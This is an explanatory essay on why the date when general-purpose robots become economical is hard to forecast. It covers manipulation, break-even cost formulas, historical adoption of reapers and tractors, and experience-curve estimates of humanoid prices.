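# Why it is hard to predict when general-purpose robots will become economical

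## What is being forecast: four different dates

General-purpose robots are machines that can handle many kinds of objects, in many tasks and places, without an engineer redesigning or reprogramming them for each one. *Toward Robotic Manipulation* (Mason, 2018) traces industrial robots to a 1956 meeting between George Devol, who invented a programmable arm, and Joe Engelberger. The meeting led to the company Unimation and the first industrial robot, the Unimate. Factories now use such arms to weld, paint and move parts, but each arm does one narrow job. Nobody knows when robots that do varied work will become cheaper than the people who do it today. The date is hard to predict partly because forecasters use "when" to refer to several different events.

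### What manipulation is

Roboticists divide what a robot does into locomotion (moving itself) and manipulation (moving other things). Mason defines manipulation more fully as an agent's "control of its environment through selective contact", which includes wiping and polishing as well as picking things up.

A welding arm does very little of this. It mainly performs what Mason calls programmed motion, carrying whatever tool an engineer has bolted to its end along a set path, precisely and repeatedly. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) give the example of an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. People have made nearly all the decisions beforehand. They chose the tool, worked out the path and arranged for every frame to arrive in the same position. Roboticists call surroundings prepared in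 this way a structured environment.

A kitchen table isn't arranged for a robot, and what is on it changes from day to day. Tonight it may hold a half-full glass, a greasy pan and some forks under a napkin. To clear it, a robot has to find each object, choose where to grip it, plan a path for the arm that avoids the lamp, and pick a place to put the object down. Making contact adds another difficulty. In Mason's example, a robot writes on a blackboard by programmed motion. If the board is slightly closer than expected, the chalk breaks, and if it is slightly farther away, the robot writes in the air. Cameras help least just before contact, because the hand tends to block the view of what it is about to touch.

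Tedrake's MIT course notes, *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), use the "simple" problem of buttoning a dress shirt to show why manipulation is difficult. Much of control theory assumes that forces change smoothly, but they jump when a finger meets an object, and the robot often does not know the object's shape or weight in advance. Moving around allows larger errors. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

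People underrate all this because their hands do it without conscious effort. Mason counted more than forty objects that the cook Julia Child moved in fourteen seconds of a cookery programme (a knife, a potato, its two halves and forty slices), although she grasped only the knife.

Some obstacles have been easier to overcome than specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot tests admits he expected that robots would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone.

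### The machines and their training

The most common machine is the fixed arm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO 2021) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves in three or more axes. "Manipulator" here means the jointed arm alone, without a gripper or tool. The arm, gripper, sensors and task program together make up a "robot system". Mason estimates that complete systems, including the work of fitting them into a factory, cost several times as much as the arms alone.

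A mobile manipulator has one or more arms on a base that moves on wheels or legs. A humanoid has a roughly human body, usually with two arms and two legs. In a draft of the same vocabulary, ISO (2025) also expects a humanoid to have a head and to move like a person. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the usual reason for the shape is that such a robot can work in places made for people.

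A humanoid robot's shape also misleads people about its abilities. Mason observes that anyone can see a sewing machine will only sew, whereas people who look at a humanoid imagine that it can do a broad range of things. Its actual abilities depend on its software, and a small change in the task may make it fail.

When a robot's software falls short, a person can control it from a distance through teleoperation. This began in the 1940s as a way to handle nuclear material from behind a shield, and surgeons and bomb-disposal teams rely on it today. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports that human operators will at first control NEO, a home humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Such a robot may be useful to its owner, but someone still has to pay for the human labour, which has only moved elsewhere.

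Teleoperation is also a way to teach robots. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a neural network on the recordings. Increasingly, they start from a robot foundation model, a network already trained on broad data, and adapt it to a particular robot and task. One common type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements.

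The hope behind foundation models is transfer, which means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot shows a good deal of transfer if it folds unfamiliar laundry in an unfamiliar house, but none if it folds the towels it practised on. Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main bottleneck for useful robots, and they advise assuming that a demonstration involves none unless the makers explicitly show it.

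### Four dates

A forecast that robots will "arrive" by some year may refer to any of these:

- The price date, when a maker sells a robot of some type below a stated price.
- The capability date, when a robot can do a particular job reliably.
- The break-even date, when using the robot costs some buyer less than human labour for the same work.
- The adoption date, when a large share of the buyers who could use such robots do use them.

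The price date is the easiest to check, but it may be almost no guide to the others. Chow (2026) reports in *US public cheers dancing Unitree robots while Congress looks to ban them* that eight G1 humanoids made by Unitree, a Hangzhou company, performed an elaborate dance routine on *America's Got Talent*. Unitree also sells a smaller, cheaper model, the R1, online and began shipping it in April 2026. It costs $4,500, so anyone who had predicted a walking humanoid for under $5,000 could claim to have been right.

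But the two versions of the R1 with a public price have no dexterous hands. According to Unitree's specifications, their arms can carry about two kilograms and their batteries last about an hour. The Robot Report described the R1 at its launch as remote-controlled, and Unitree said that autonomy "requires secondary development", meaning further programming by the buyer. The standard model does not support such programming. Buyers who want it must order the educational edition, whose price Unitree does not publish.

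Even a free standard R1 would bring a factory no closer to replacing an hour of anyone's work. *Humanoid robots*, an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, similarly finds that Unitree's humanoids in general are better suited to demonstration and research than to industry.

A capability date means little until the forecaster names the job and the standard, because two people could agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether the date had passed. In *The Robots Cometh*, a TIME profile by Campbell (2026), Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, says robots will be ready for large-scale commercial use once they can carry out 80% of spoken commands in a place that is 80% unfamiliar to them. This standard usefully emphasises transfer to new settings, but it doesn't specify which commands count, and a robot that fails one time in five would be useless for many jobs. For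 picking goods in a warehouse, Rivière and Denain set the standard at more than 99%.

Skill with objects is also only one part of capability. McKinsey argues that humanoids must cross separate thresholds for safe operation without fences, stamina to last a shift, dexterity and cost before they can become ordinary co-workers. If that is right, the date depends on whichever threshold is crossed last, and a dexterous robot that had to stay in a cage or recharge every two hours would not yet qualify.

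The break-even date depends on the buyer as well as the robot, so even one model has a range of dates. The calculation compares the robot's cost for a given amount of useful work with the wages the buyer would otherwise pay. A firm that pays well for night shifts may therefore break even long before a workshop where labour is cheap. The five grades that Rivière and Denain give to robot tasks show the gap between ability and profit. A task can rank as "validated in lab" once a robot does most of it with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions, but the top grade, "production deployment", requires "proven economic value".

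Adoption comes later still, because the first buyer to save money is by definition unusual. Sales figures can mislead, since laboratories and entertainers buy robots for reasons other than saving wages. Narrow machines can also spread widely without general-purpose manipulation. Robot toys and vacuum cleaners were already in people's homes when Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara warned in *Challenges for robot manipulation* (2007) that many other promising uses would remain impossible without advances in manipulation.

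### Why factories and homes differ

A factory can arrange its surroundings around the robot by fixing the lighting, delivering parts in trays and keeping people out of the area. Rivière and Denain credit the success of warehouse picking, where robots handle thousands of kinds of object, largely to conditions of this sort. A family cannot fence off its kitchen, and its home changes constantly as people buy new pans, swap the duvet and move the sofa. They will not retrain a robot each time, so a household robot can hardly do without transfer, which is a convenience in some factories.

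Hours of use matter as much. Rivière and Denain find that robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people, and they note that a twenty-hour working day can make up for this. In twenty hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours' worth of human work, about a shift, but one working at a tenth of human speed does only two. The faster robot could do a household's two hours of daily chores while the family was out. But a factory would get almost seven hours of human work from it each day, so at the same purchase price the household would pay more than three times as much for each hour of work. McKinsey accordingly expects that homes may need lower prices than industry.

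Some standards are lower at home. Rivière and Denain think reliability above 90% in laundry and cleaning would be enough to open a large consumer market, which is well below what they require in a warehouse. That seems plausible when a failure means a badly folded shirt, but much less so when the robot is handling a wine glass or a hot pan. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) judges in *Home robots can already walk* that such hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

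In factories, a general-purpose robot must compete with special-purpose machines as well as with people. A purpose-built machine will usually win where one task repeats all day. Rivière and Denain describe a view that manufacturing has already split into narrow tasks for machines and thinking tasks for people, so more dexterous robots would add little. The counterargument is that such robots could bring automation to smaller firms that cannot justify a custom assembly line. The number of factories with a break-even date worth forecasting depends partly on which view is closer to the truth.

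A construction site is a workplace, but it is as unstructured and changeable as a home, and it is hard for robots for the same reasons. The distinction between the two settings is therefore not the same as the one between business and private life.

### Why AI forecasters care about the date

A company that trains a better language model can run many copies of it the same day on computers it already has. Robot software is just as easy to copy, and Unitree sends updates to the R1 over the network, but each additional robot has to be built in a factory with its own motors, gearboxes and battery. AI could therefore transform work done at a screen well before it transforms work in kitchens and warehouses, and a forecast of its effect on the whole economy has to estimate that delay.

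Skill does not carry over automatically either. Mason's example is chess, in which computers reached world-champion level while people still had to move the pieces for them. What people find hard is often easier for machines than what people find effortless, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Recent tests by Anthropic, the AI company, found something similar in current systems: general AI models handled objects far worse when they controlled a robot directly than when they worked through a vision-language-action model. But the newest general models are getting good at supervising these robot models, and the strongest already help with tasks that the robot model cannot do alone. Progress in general AI therefore helps robots somewhat, though forecasters disagree about how much.

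Several kinds of evidence can help narrow the four dates, but no single kind narrows all of them. Break-even calculations show how cheap and productive a robot must be before a buyer saves money, and the history of older machines shows how quickly other buyers follow. Current robot prices and experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the number of units built, help narrow the price date. Laboratory tests measure what robots can do, while records from robots at work show whether they can do it outside the laboratory and profitably. Estimates of how fast industry could build robots put a limit on adoption. Forecasts by experts, analysts and companies are also evidence, as is the record of earlier forecasts, some of which were too early and some too late.

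## Break-even calculations and the economics of adoption

The break-even date depends on what a buyer pays for a robot to do an hour's worth of human work. A short formula gives this cost, but plausible changes to its inputs can change the result by a factor of three or more, and buyers differ too much for one result to apply to all of them.

### The cost of an hour of human work

The largest expense of owning a robot is usually the upfront installed cost, P, which is the price of the machine plus whatever it takes to put it to work, such as grippers, safety equipment, software and integration. The owner spreads P over the robot's life by charging a fraction of it, a, to each year. If the robot lasts three years, a is one third, ignoring interest. The owner also pays M each year for upkeep, which includes repairs, parts and electricity. The machine's cost per running hour is then (aP + M)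 / H, where H is the number of hours the robot runs in a year.

A person also has to supervise the robot. If one person supervises ten robots, each robot takes a tenth of that person's time, so s = 0.1. Supervision adds s·w to the cost of each hour the robot runs, where w is the person's hourly cost.

A running hour of a robot usually produces less than an hour of a person's work. Let v be the robot's speed relative to a person and q the share of its work that is acceptable. A robot that works at half speed and gets 95% of its work right does 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 hours of human work per running hour. Dividing by that figure gives the cost per human-equivalent hour, c:

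c = [(aP + M)/H + s·w] / (v·q)

With made-up but reasonable inputs, a factory robot costs $60,000 installed, lasts three years and needs $10,000 a year in upkeep. It runs 4,000 hours a year, about two shifts, and takes up a tenth of the time of a supervisor who costs $30 an hour. The machine costs $7.50 per running hour and supervision adds $3, for a total of $10.50. Dividing this by 0.475 gives about $22, which interest at 8% would raise to about $24.

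The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the factory example | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| No change | $22 |
| Price halved to $30,000 | $17 |
| Robot free | $12 |
| Speed doubled to match a person | $11 |
| One supervisor for 50 robots | $17 |
| One full-time operator for each robot | $79 |
| 2,000 running hours a year | $38 |

Speed matters more than purchase price in this example because the cost per unit of work is the total cost, including upkeep and supervision, divided by speed. A $60,000 robot that keeps up with a person is slightly cheaper per unit of work than a free robot that works at half the speed. A faster arm may wear out sooner or need a safety fence, which would offset some of the savings. As the row for a full-time operator shows, teleoperation cannot save on wages in this example unless the operator costs much less than the worker.

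Whether a robot that costs $22 an hour saves money depends on what the factory pays for labour now. In a year, the robot does 1,900 hours' worth of human work, roughly one full-time job. If that labour costs $30 an hour, the factory saves $35,000 a year after upkeep and supervision, and the payback period is about 21 months. If the labour costs $20 an hour, the payback period is three years and nine months, and the robot wears out before it has paid for itself.

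The formula leaves out the cost of damage. Suppose a person does 60 operations an hour and each failed operation ruins a $5 part. A robot with 95% reliability would fail about three times while matching that hour's output, which adds $16 and brings the total cost to $38. At 99% reliability, the total is only $24. Without the cost of damage, the same improvement would save only $1, so counting failures only as lost time can badly understate the value of the last few percentage points of reliability.

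A home robot, by contrast, might cost $20,000, last five years, need $1,000 of maintenance a year and run two hours a day. If it works at a quarter of human speed and 90% of its work is acceptable, it costs about $30 per human-equivalent hour. The hourly cost is this high, even though the robot is much cheaper than the factory's and has no supervisor, because it does only 27 minutes' worth of human work a day. Breaking one $10 glass a week would add about $3 to the hourly cost, and a remote operator paid $20 an hour to step in for a tenth of the running time would add nearly $9.

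If the same robot ran for eight hours a day at the same upkeep, the cost would fall below $8. But that would require nearly two hours' worth of chores every day that the robot could do. A robot with a wider range of skills has more useful hours of work in a home, so its range affects the cost of its work as well as which jobs it can do.

### Why published calculations disagree

Published cost estimates range from $2 an hour to amounts too high for most buyers. Much of the gap comes from what each author leaves out.

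Seba, Dorr and Libby of RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruptions, give a low estimate in *Near-zero cost labor*. They estimate that humanoids would enter the market from 2025 at $2 to $10 an hour. They divide a lifetime cost of $40,000 to $200,000 by about 20,000 hours, or 7,000 hours a year for three years. This sets both v and q in the formula to 1, so an hour of the robot's time counts as a full hour of human work. They point out that a robot does not check its phone or take breaks, but this does not make up for how slowly it works with its hands.

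*Models Matter* (Voigt and Haddadin, 2026) uses the same 20,000 hours and arrives at $12 per human-equivalent hour. Its robot costs $60,000, or $3 per running hour, which is well inside the RethinkX range. The figure rises to $12 only because the paper assumes the robot works at a quarter of a person's speed. At that speed, the RethinkX robots would cost $8 to $40 per human-equivalent hour.

The $12 estimate is based on robots doing real assembly sequences from four manufacturing companies, with their speeds compared against a standard method for timing human work. It is the best grounded of these estimates, but it applies to a narrow kind of work. Rigid fixtures held the parts, and the researchers showed each robot the exact target position in advance. The calculation includes only the robot's purchase price and speed. If the robot ran around the clock but needed the same upkeep and supervision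 as in the factory example, the figure would rise to nearly $29. The researchers were also estimating the cost of their own method, and they say the economic case depends on its near-perfect reliability.

The investment bank William Blair estimates that a humanoid costs $100,000 today and expects the price to fall to between $20,000 and $30,000 once factories produce at scale. Operating costs could then drop below $10 per hour by the early 2030s. Falling prices alone would achieve this only if the bank means running hours. At a price of $25,000, with everything else as in the factory example, the robot costs less than $8 per running hour but $16 per human-equivalent hour. To bring the cost per human-equivalent hour below $10, the robot would also have to reach about 80% of human speed.

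Edwards (2026) is more sceptical in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*. He reports that one leading developer puts the cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot, so a buyer would have to run it around the clock before it began to make economic sense. The formula supports this. At $300,000 spread over three years, with one supervisor for every 50 robots (a ratio Edwards considers achievable), the factory robot costs about $59 per human-equivalent hour when it works two shifts. Doubling its hours to 8,000 a year lowers this to about $30, if upkeep costs do not rise.

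Edwards also compares humanoids with specialised machines, which the other calculations leave out. A firm with enough work to keep a humanoid busy day and night could buy a specialised machine for the same money. In parcel sorting, he says, the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 picks an hour, against 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised robots. Costing less than human workers may therefore not be enough in the factories where a humanoid would get the most use. Smaller firms without such machines tend to have fewer hours of work for a robot.

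Each of these authors has an interest in the question. William Blair writes for investors, and RethinkX applies a theory of disruption named after its lead author. Edwards is co-founder and chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling systems in which people supervise robots remotely, so humanoids could compete with his products. These interests could bias their estimates in different directions, but readers can check most of the disagreement by comparing the assumptions behind each figure about speed, hours, supervision and price.

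### The reaper and the size of the farm

People made optimistic break-even calculations long before robots existed. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper, recounts an 1851 estimate for the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. The reaper supposedly did the work of twelve men at $1.50 a day, so it would pay for itself in just over five days of harvesting. But the estimate assumed a yield that farmers reached in only about three years out of ten, and it ignored the frequent breakdowns.

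Obed Hussey patented his mechanical reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, but large numbers of farmers began buying reapers only in the mid-1850s, according to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016). Historians used to attribute the rise in sales to the Crimean War, which cut grain exports from Russia and pushed up the price of wheat. In 1966 the economist Paul David proposed instead that most American farms had previously been too small to justify buying a reaper.

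He uses a threshold model. A reaper costs its owner about the same each year whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, but the wages it saves grow with every acre. The break-even acreage is the yearly cost divided by the saving per acre. If a reaper cost $30 a year and saved $1 an acre, it would pay on any farm with more than 30 acres of grain. If wages then rose so that it saved $1.50 an acre, the threshold would fall to 20 acres without any change in the machine.

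David estimated that the threshold in the early 1850s was about 46 acres, 21 more than the average farm had in wheat. Within a few years the gap had narrowed to five acres. Rhodes explains that farms were growing as grain production moved west, and the threshold was falling because railway building had raised wages relative to the price of reapers.

The economist Alan Olmstead criticized this account in 1975. He argued that neighbours could share a reaper, so the relevant acreage was all the grain one machine would cut, even if it belonged to several farmers. A quarter of the purchases he sampled from the McCormick company's sales records were joint. He also objected that David had treated the reaper as a finished product from the start, although engineers had spent decades turning a crude and unreliable prototype into a good machine. He added that a farmer who owned a reaper might plant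 more wheat as a result, so farm size was partly a result of adoption. In a later reply to a critic, *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, Olmstead called his corrections to David's numbers the least important of his objections.

These objections also apply to robots. Small firms might rent or share a robot, and might rearrange their work to suit it, so a break-even point calculated for the firm as it is now could be too pessimistic. Because machines improve after they are invented, it is also hard to decide when to start measuring the delay in adoption. A forecaster who measured the reaper's delay from the patents of the 1830s would have started with a machine that few farmers had good reason to buy.

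David compared the threshold only with the average farm. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, used the whole range of farm sizes, which let him predict how many reapers farmers would buy. His predictions followed the actual path of adoption fairly well, including the S-shaped curve that results when adoption is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again. Reversing David's ranking, he found that better design explained more of the growth in adoption than larger farms did, and larger farms more than changes in wages and prices.

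Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve even if buyers' attitudes don't change. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 workplaces, 50 pay more than $40 an hour for labour, 150 pay between $30 and $40, 600 pay between $20 and $30, and the rest pay less. When a robot's hourly cost falls from $50 to $40, it becomes worthwhile for the first 50. A fall to $30 adds 150 workplaces, and a fall to $20 adds another 600. Pomfret calls the part of such a range with the most buyers a critical region, in which changes that previously made almost no difference have a much greater effect.

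Early sales are therefore a poor guide to how far away mass adoption is. Sales would be fairly similar at a cost of $40 and a cost of $31, even if $31 is just above the point at which the largest group of buyers would adopt. Forecasters would need to know how labour costs, running hours and suitable tasks vary among potential buyers, as well as the robot's average cost. Location alone makes a large difference. Voigt and Haddadin find that their $12 robot costs less than assembly workers in every high-wage economy they examined, but is only approaching break-even in China and Mexico.

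### What tractors add: wages and uses

Tractors took decades to replace horses on American farms, although their price fell early. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, which covers 1910 to 1960, Manuelli and Seshadri find that the real price of a tractor, adjusted for improvements in quality, fell steeply until the mid-1920s and barely changed after that. Adoption sped up only after 1940. Farmers kept more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960.

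Manuelli and Seshadri argue that tractors spread slowly because they were still improving and, more importantly, because horses became relatively unprofitable only once wages rose. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so cheap labour kept horses competitive. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. In their model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and workers and can rent any of them freely. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely reproduced the spread of the tractor. Another possible explanation is that something held farmers back, such as a lack of credit or information, but the model fits closely without assuming this.

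A model without obstacles to adoption could fit the data even if farmers did face some. But its fit shows that a forecaster in 1920 could have predicted tractor prices perfectly and still missed the date of mass adoption by twenty years, because adoption also depended on the wages of the 1930s and 1940s. Robot forecasts depend on future wages too. Labour shortages would bring break-even sooner, while a recession, or an influx of displaced office workers into manual jobs, could delay it.

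An average price also hides differences in what the machine could do. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) points out that early tractors suited wheat much better than corn. Their low clearance and fixed wheels made them impractical for weeding between rows of growing plants. They could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops such as corn. A 1922 study found that a corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs a tractor could not do, and that five or six horses could run the entire farm. A tractor would therefore have replaced one or two horses at most.

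In 1925, International Harvester began selling the Farmall, a tractor that could do both kinds of work, and competitors soon copied it. Gross finds from county records that tractors spread fastest in wheat country in the late 1920s and in corn country in the 1930s, even after accounting for differences in farm size, credit and local prices. This is good evidence that new uses mattered. Wages could also have played a large role, since the other study uses national totals, which don't separate one kind of farm from another.

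The Farmall tractor arrived when it did almost by accident. In 1921 International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding the project, and it survived only because the company's president had set aside special money. Ford, which then dominated the market, had no such project.

Even after a machine becomes worthwhile for some buyers, how quickly others will follow is hard to guess from past cases. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Hybrid corn took as little as four years in some places, and steam locomotives took 54. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, reports that an innovation's profitability and the investment it required relative to a firm's assets explain the adoption rates of twelve industrial innovations very well. However, the fit also relies on a separate constant for each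 industry, which nobody can estimate for general-purpose robots until many firms have bought them.

### The last few tasks

The corn farmer's horses are an example of a general problem. Robots may take over most tasks at a site without removing most of its labour cost, because the remaining tasks still need people there.

Suppose two people work the night shift in a workshop, and robots learn to do 90% of their tasks. The other 10% are clearing jams and dealing with late deliveries, which happen at unpredictable times. One person has to stay to handle them, so the firm saves only 50% of the wages. If only one person had worked the shift, it would have saved nothing. A plant with hundreds of workers could combine the leftover tasks into fewer full-time jobs and save much closer to 90% of the wages.

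Having people on site costs more than their wages. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, argue that a factory with 70% of its tasks automated still needs break rooms, parking, comfortable temperatures, shift schedules and safety procedures for the people who do the rest. In their model, a factory saves money by removing all this only once robots can do more than a critical share of the tasks, which they put at 90% to 98% for most industries. They suggest about 92% for consumer electronics, which would leave roughly six of a phone's 75 assembly steps to a small technical crew.

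Reliability has a similar threshold in their model. If a production line has n stations and each works correctly with probability ρ, the chance that a whole cycle runs without a failure is ρⁿ. With 50 stations, 99% reliability at each gives a clean cycle only 60% of the time, so someone has to watch the line almost constantly. At 99.9% reliability, 95% of cycles are clean. At 99.99%, 99.5% are, and they think remote staff could then handle the exceptions without anyone on site.

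These thresholds are the paper's own estimates, which it describes as order-of-magnitude figures that still need experimental testing. All three of its authors are affiliated with a robotics company, LeTau Robotics. The paper defines reliability as the chance of completing a whole shift without human help, but its production-line example uses the chance of success in a single operation, which is a far easier standard. The example also assumes that any failure spoils the cycle, whereas many factories keep extra parts between stations so that one station can stop briefly without halting the others.

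The basic argument survives these problems, because it assumes only that people come in whole numbers and bring fixed costs. It complicates forecasts, because a steady improvement in what robots can do will not produce a steady improvement in what they save. Going from 50% to 80% of tasks may save a small site very little, while going from 95% to 100% may save a great deal. Unlike older machines, a general-purpose robot might learn the leftover tasks too, but until it does, the buyer pays for both the robot and the person.

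### Why a buyer may wait

A buyer may do better to wait than to buy a robot this year, even if the robot would already pay for itself. In *On Technological Expectations* (1976), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that buyers who expect a technology to improve quickly have good reason to delay, because a machine bought today may soon be obsolete.

Suppose a factory will close one of its production lines in five years. A robot that would last until then costs $60,000 and saves $13,000 a year after running costs. Bought now, it saves $65,000 in total, for a profit of $5,000. But if the price falls by 25% a year, the same robot will cost $45,000 next year. It will then save $52,000 over the remaining four years, for a profit of $7,000. Waiting another year would reduce the profit to $5,250, so the best plan is to buy next year. In this simple case, the factory should wait as long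 as the next year's fall in price is larger than a year's savings.

The 25% roughly matches the prediction by Seba and colleagues at RethinkX that the cost of a robot's labour will fall at least tenfold every eight years. They also give the first robots a financial life of only three years because better ones will replace them so soon. That assumption is reasonable, but it is also a reason to wait, which is hard to reconcile with their expectation that customers will take robots as fast as factories can make them.

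Expected falls in robot prices also make renting more expensive. In Manuelli and Seshadri's tractor model, the yearly rent on a machine equals its price today minus the present value of its resale price next year. If buyers expect machines to become much cheaper, the resale price falls and the rent rises. A robot company that offers subscriptions takes on the risk of obsolescence from its customers, but it has to charge them for it.

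Uncertainty gives buyers a further reason to wait, as Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). If a firm cannot get its money back after buying, being able to decide later is valuable. In the example of the five-year production line, the price might stay at $60,000 while the robot is equally likely to save $24,000 or $2,000 a year. The average saving is still $13,000 a year, so buying now has an expected profit of $5,000. If the firm can first watch a similar factory for a year, it will buy only if the robot saves the larger amount, for a profit of $36,000 over the remaining four years. Otherwise it buys nothing and loses nothing, so the expected profit from waiting is $18,000.

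Real buyers can often learn more cheaply by trying one robot, and some will buy early because they cannot find workers. Still, a firm that follows this reasoning will want savings well above the break-even level before it places a large order. If many firms wait for each other, they also delay the sales that makers need to lower their costs. Adoption can therefore come later than the break-even date even if every buyer calculates correctly, and the delay may be longer the faster people expect robots to improve.

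### What households might pay

There is much less evidence about households, whose willingness to pay is harder to estimate from wages. A factory replaces labour it already pays for, whereas most families would be replacing their own unpaid time, and they differ widely in how much they value an hour of it.

The formula can at least turn those values into prices. With the upkeep, speed and hours of the home example, a household that values an hour of chores at $30 could pay a little under $20,000 for the robot. At $15 an hour the limit falls to about $7,300, and at $10 to about $3,200. The limit falls faster than the value of time because the household must first cover the $1,000 of upkeep. A robot that did twice as much useful work each day would more than double all three prices.

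Families who pay a cleaner can compare the robot's cost with the cleaner's wage, but if the robot can tidy and vacuum but not scrub a shower, they may keep the cleaner, perhaps for the same minimum visit. Other families may care about things that no hourly figure measures. Some will refuse to have a robot with a camera in the bedroom at any price, especially if a stranger can look through it. Someone who would have to move into care without a robot's help might reasonably pay far more than the value of the chores.

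Surveys are a weak guide to what people will pay for a robot, because people often say they would pay more for a product than they actually do. Early orders come from enthusiasts, who may want a robot whether or not it saves them time. Subscription renewals would be better evidence, since by then customers know how much housework the robot does.

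## Experience curves and their margins of error

A break-even calculation takes the robot's price as given. Forecasters usually estimate the price five or ten years ahead using experience curves, which have worked reasonably well for many products. But economists have measured the typical errors of these curves, and for robots, errors of that size could shift the date when they reach a given price by decades.

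### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of aeroplane manufacturing. He reported that the cost of a particular aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found the same pattern in products as different as transistors, beer and solar panels, and they call it the experience curve or Wright's law. In symbols,

C(x) = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−b)

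Here C₀ is the cost of one unit when factories have made x₀ units in total, and C(x) is the cost when they have made x. Each doubling of the total multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, which is 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8 and the learning rate is 20%.

Experience curves relate cost to the total number of units made so far, rather than to annual output. A factory that makes 1,000 robots a year doubles its total in its second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. Costs therefore fall at a steady pace only if annual output keeps growing.

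### Todd's estimate for humanoids

In January 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd applied the law to humanoids in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He put their price at about $100,000 and world output at perhaps 10,000 a year, and used solar power's learning rate of 20%. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so a robot would then cost $100,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $10,700. Todd rounds this to $10,000, roughly what it costs to make a car.

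He reaches a lower estimate by comparing materials. A humanoid uses about a tenth as much material as a car, so he thinks it might eventually cost $1,000, which he doubles to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make. One reader of the post objected that cars can work with loosely fitting parts, while a robot's many joints need the kind of precision found in surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which cost far more for their size.

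Todd also estimates running costs. A $10,000 robot that works without a break for three years costs about $0.40 an hour, and maintenance roughly doubles that. Electricity adds three cents. Computing for the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects it to become negligible within six years, which would bring the total below $1. Like the RethinkX estimate, his treats each hour of the robot's time as a full hour of human work and leaves out supervision. A $10,700 robot would cost about $10 per human-equivalent hour if its hours, speed and supervision matched the earlier factory example and its yearly upkeep were a third of its price. More than $6 of that would be for supervision, a cost that the experience curve for hardware does not cover.

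The price depends heavily on the learning rate. Todd chose 20% as a reasonable middle point because estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. After ten doublings, the robot would cost about $60,000 at a rate of 5% and about $600 at 40%.

The investment firm ARK Invest used an even steeper curve, with a learning rate of roughly 50% for industrial robots. It predicted that they would cost less than $11,000 each by 2025, while the Boston Consulting Group expected $24,000. ARK's forecast needed only about one and a half doublings. After ten doublings at the same rate, Todd's humanoid would cost less than $100, which is hardly believable for a machine full of motors and batteries. A very high learning rate may describe a few doublings well but be useless for a long forecast.

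### From doublings to years

William Blair, like many other forecasters, predicts that the price of a humanoid will fall to $20,000 to $30,000. The table shows what it would take for the price to fall from $100,000 to $20,000 if total production doubled every year or grew by 30% a year. Todd treats 30% as a lower bound because many large companies have sustained that rate. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines which rates factories and suppliers could support.

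| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Growth in total production | Years if the total doubles yearly | Years if it grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 40,000-fold | 15 | 40 |
| 20% | 7 | 150-fold | 7 | 19 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 23-fold | 4.5 | 12 |

The effects of the two uncertainties multiply. Going from a 30% to a 10% learning rate makes the wait more than three times as long, and slower growth in production makes it more than two and a half times as long. Together they lengthen it from four and a half years to forty. Fast learning and fast production growth are also likely to occur together, because a robot that gets cheaper quickly should sell faster. This makes the shortest and longest waits more likely than they would be if the two were unrelated.

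Todd counts ten doublings of yearly output, but Wright's law applies to doublings of the total number ever built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the effects of very rapid AI progress, redoes his calculation in a footnote, assuming that makers have built 100,000 humanoids so far. A 100,000-fold increase in that total is 16.6 doublings, which at a 20% reduction per doubling would cut the cost by about 97.5%, to $2,500.

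The predicted price can depend a good deal on how many robots have already been built. Suppose output doubles every year for ten years, from 10,000 robots a year to about 10 million. If makers had built 20,000 robots at the start, the total grows about a thousandfold and Todd's $10,700 is right. If they had built 100,000, the same production raises the total only 206-fold, or 7.7 doublings, and the robot costs $18,000.

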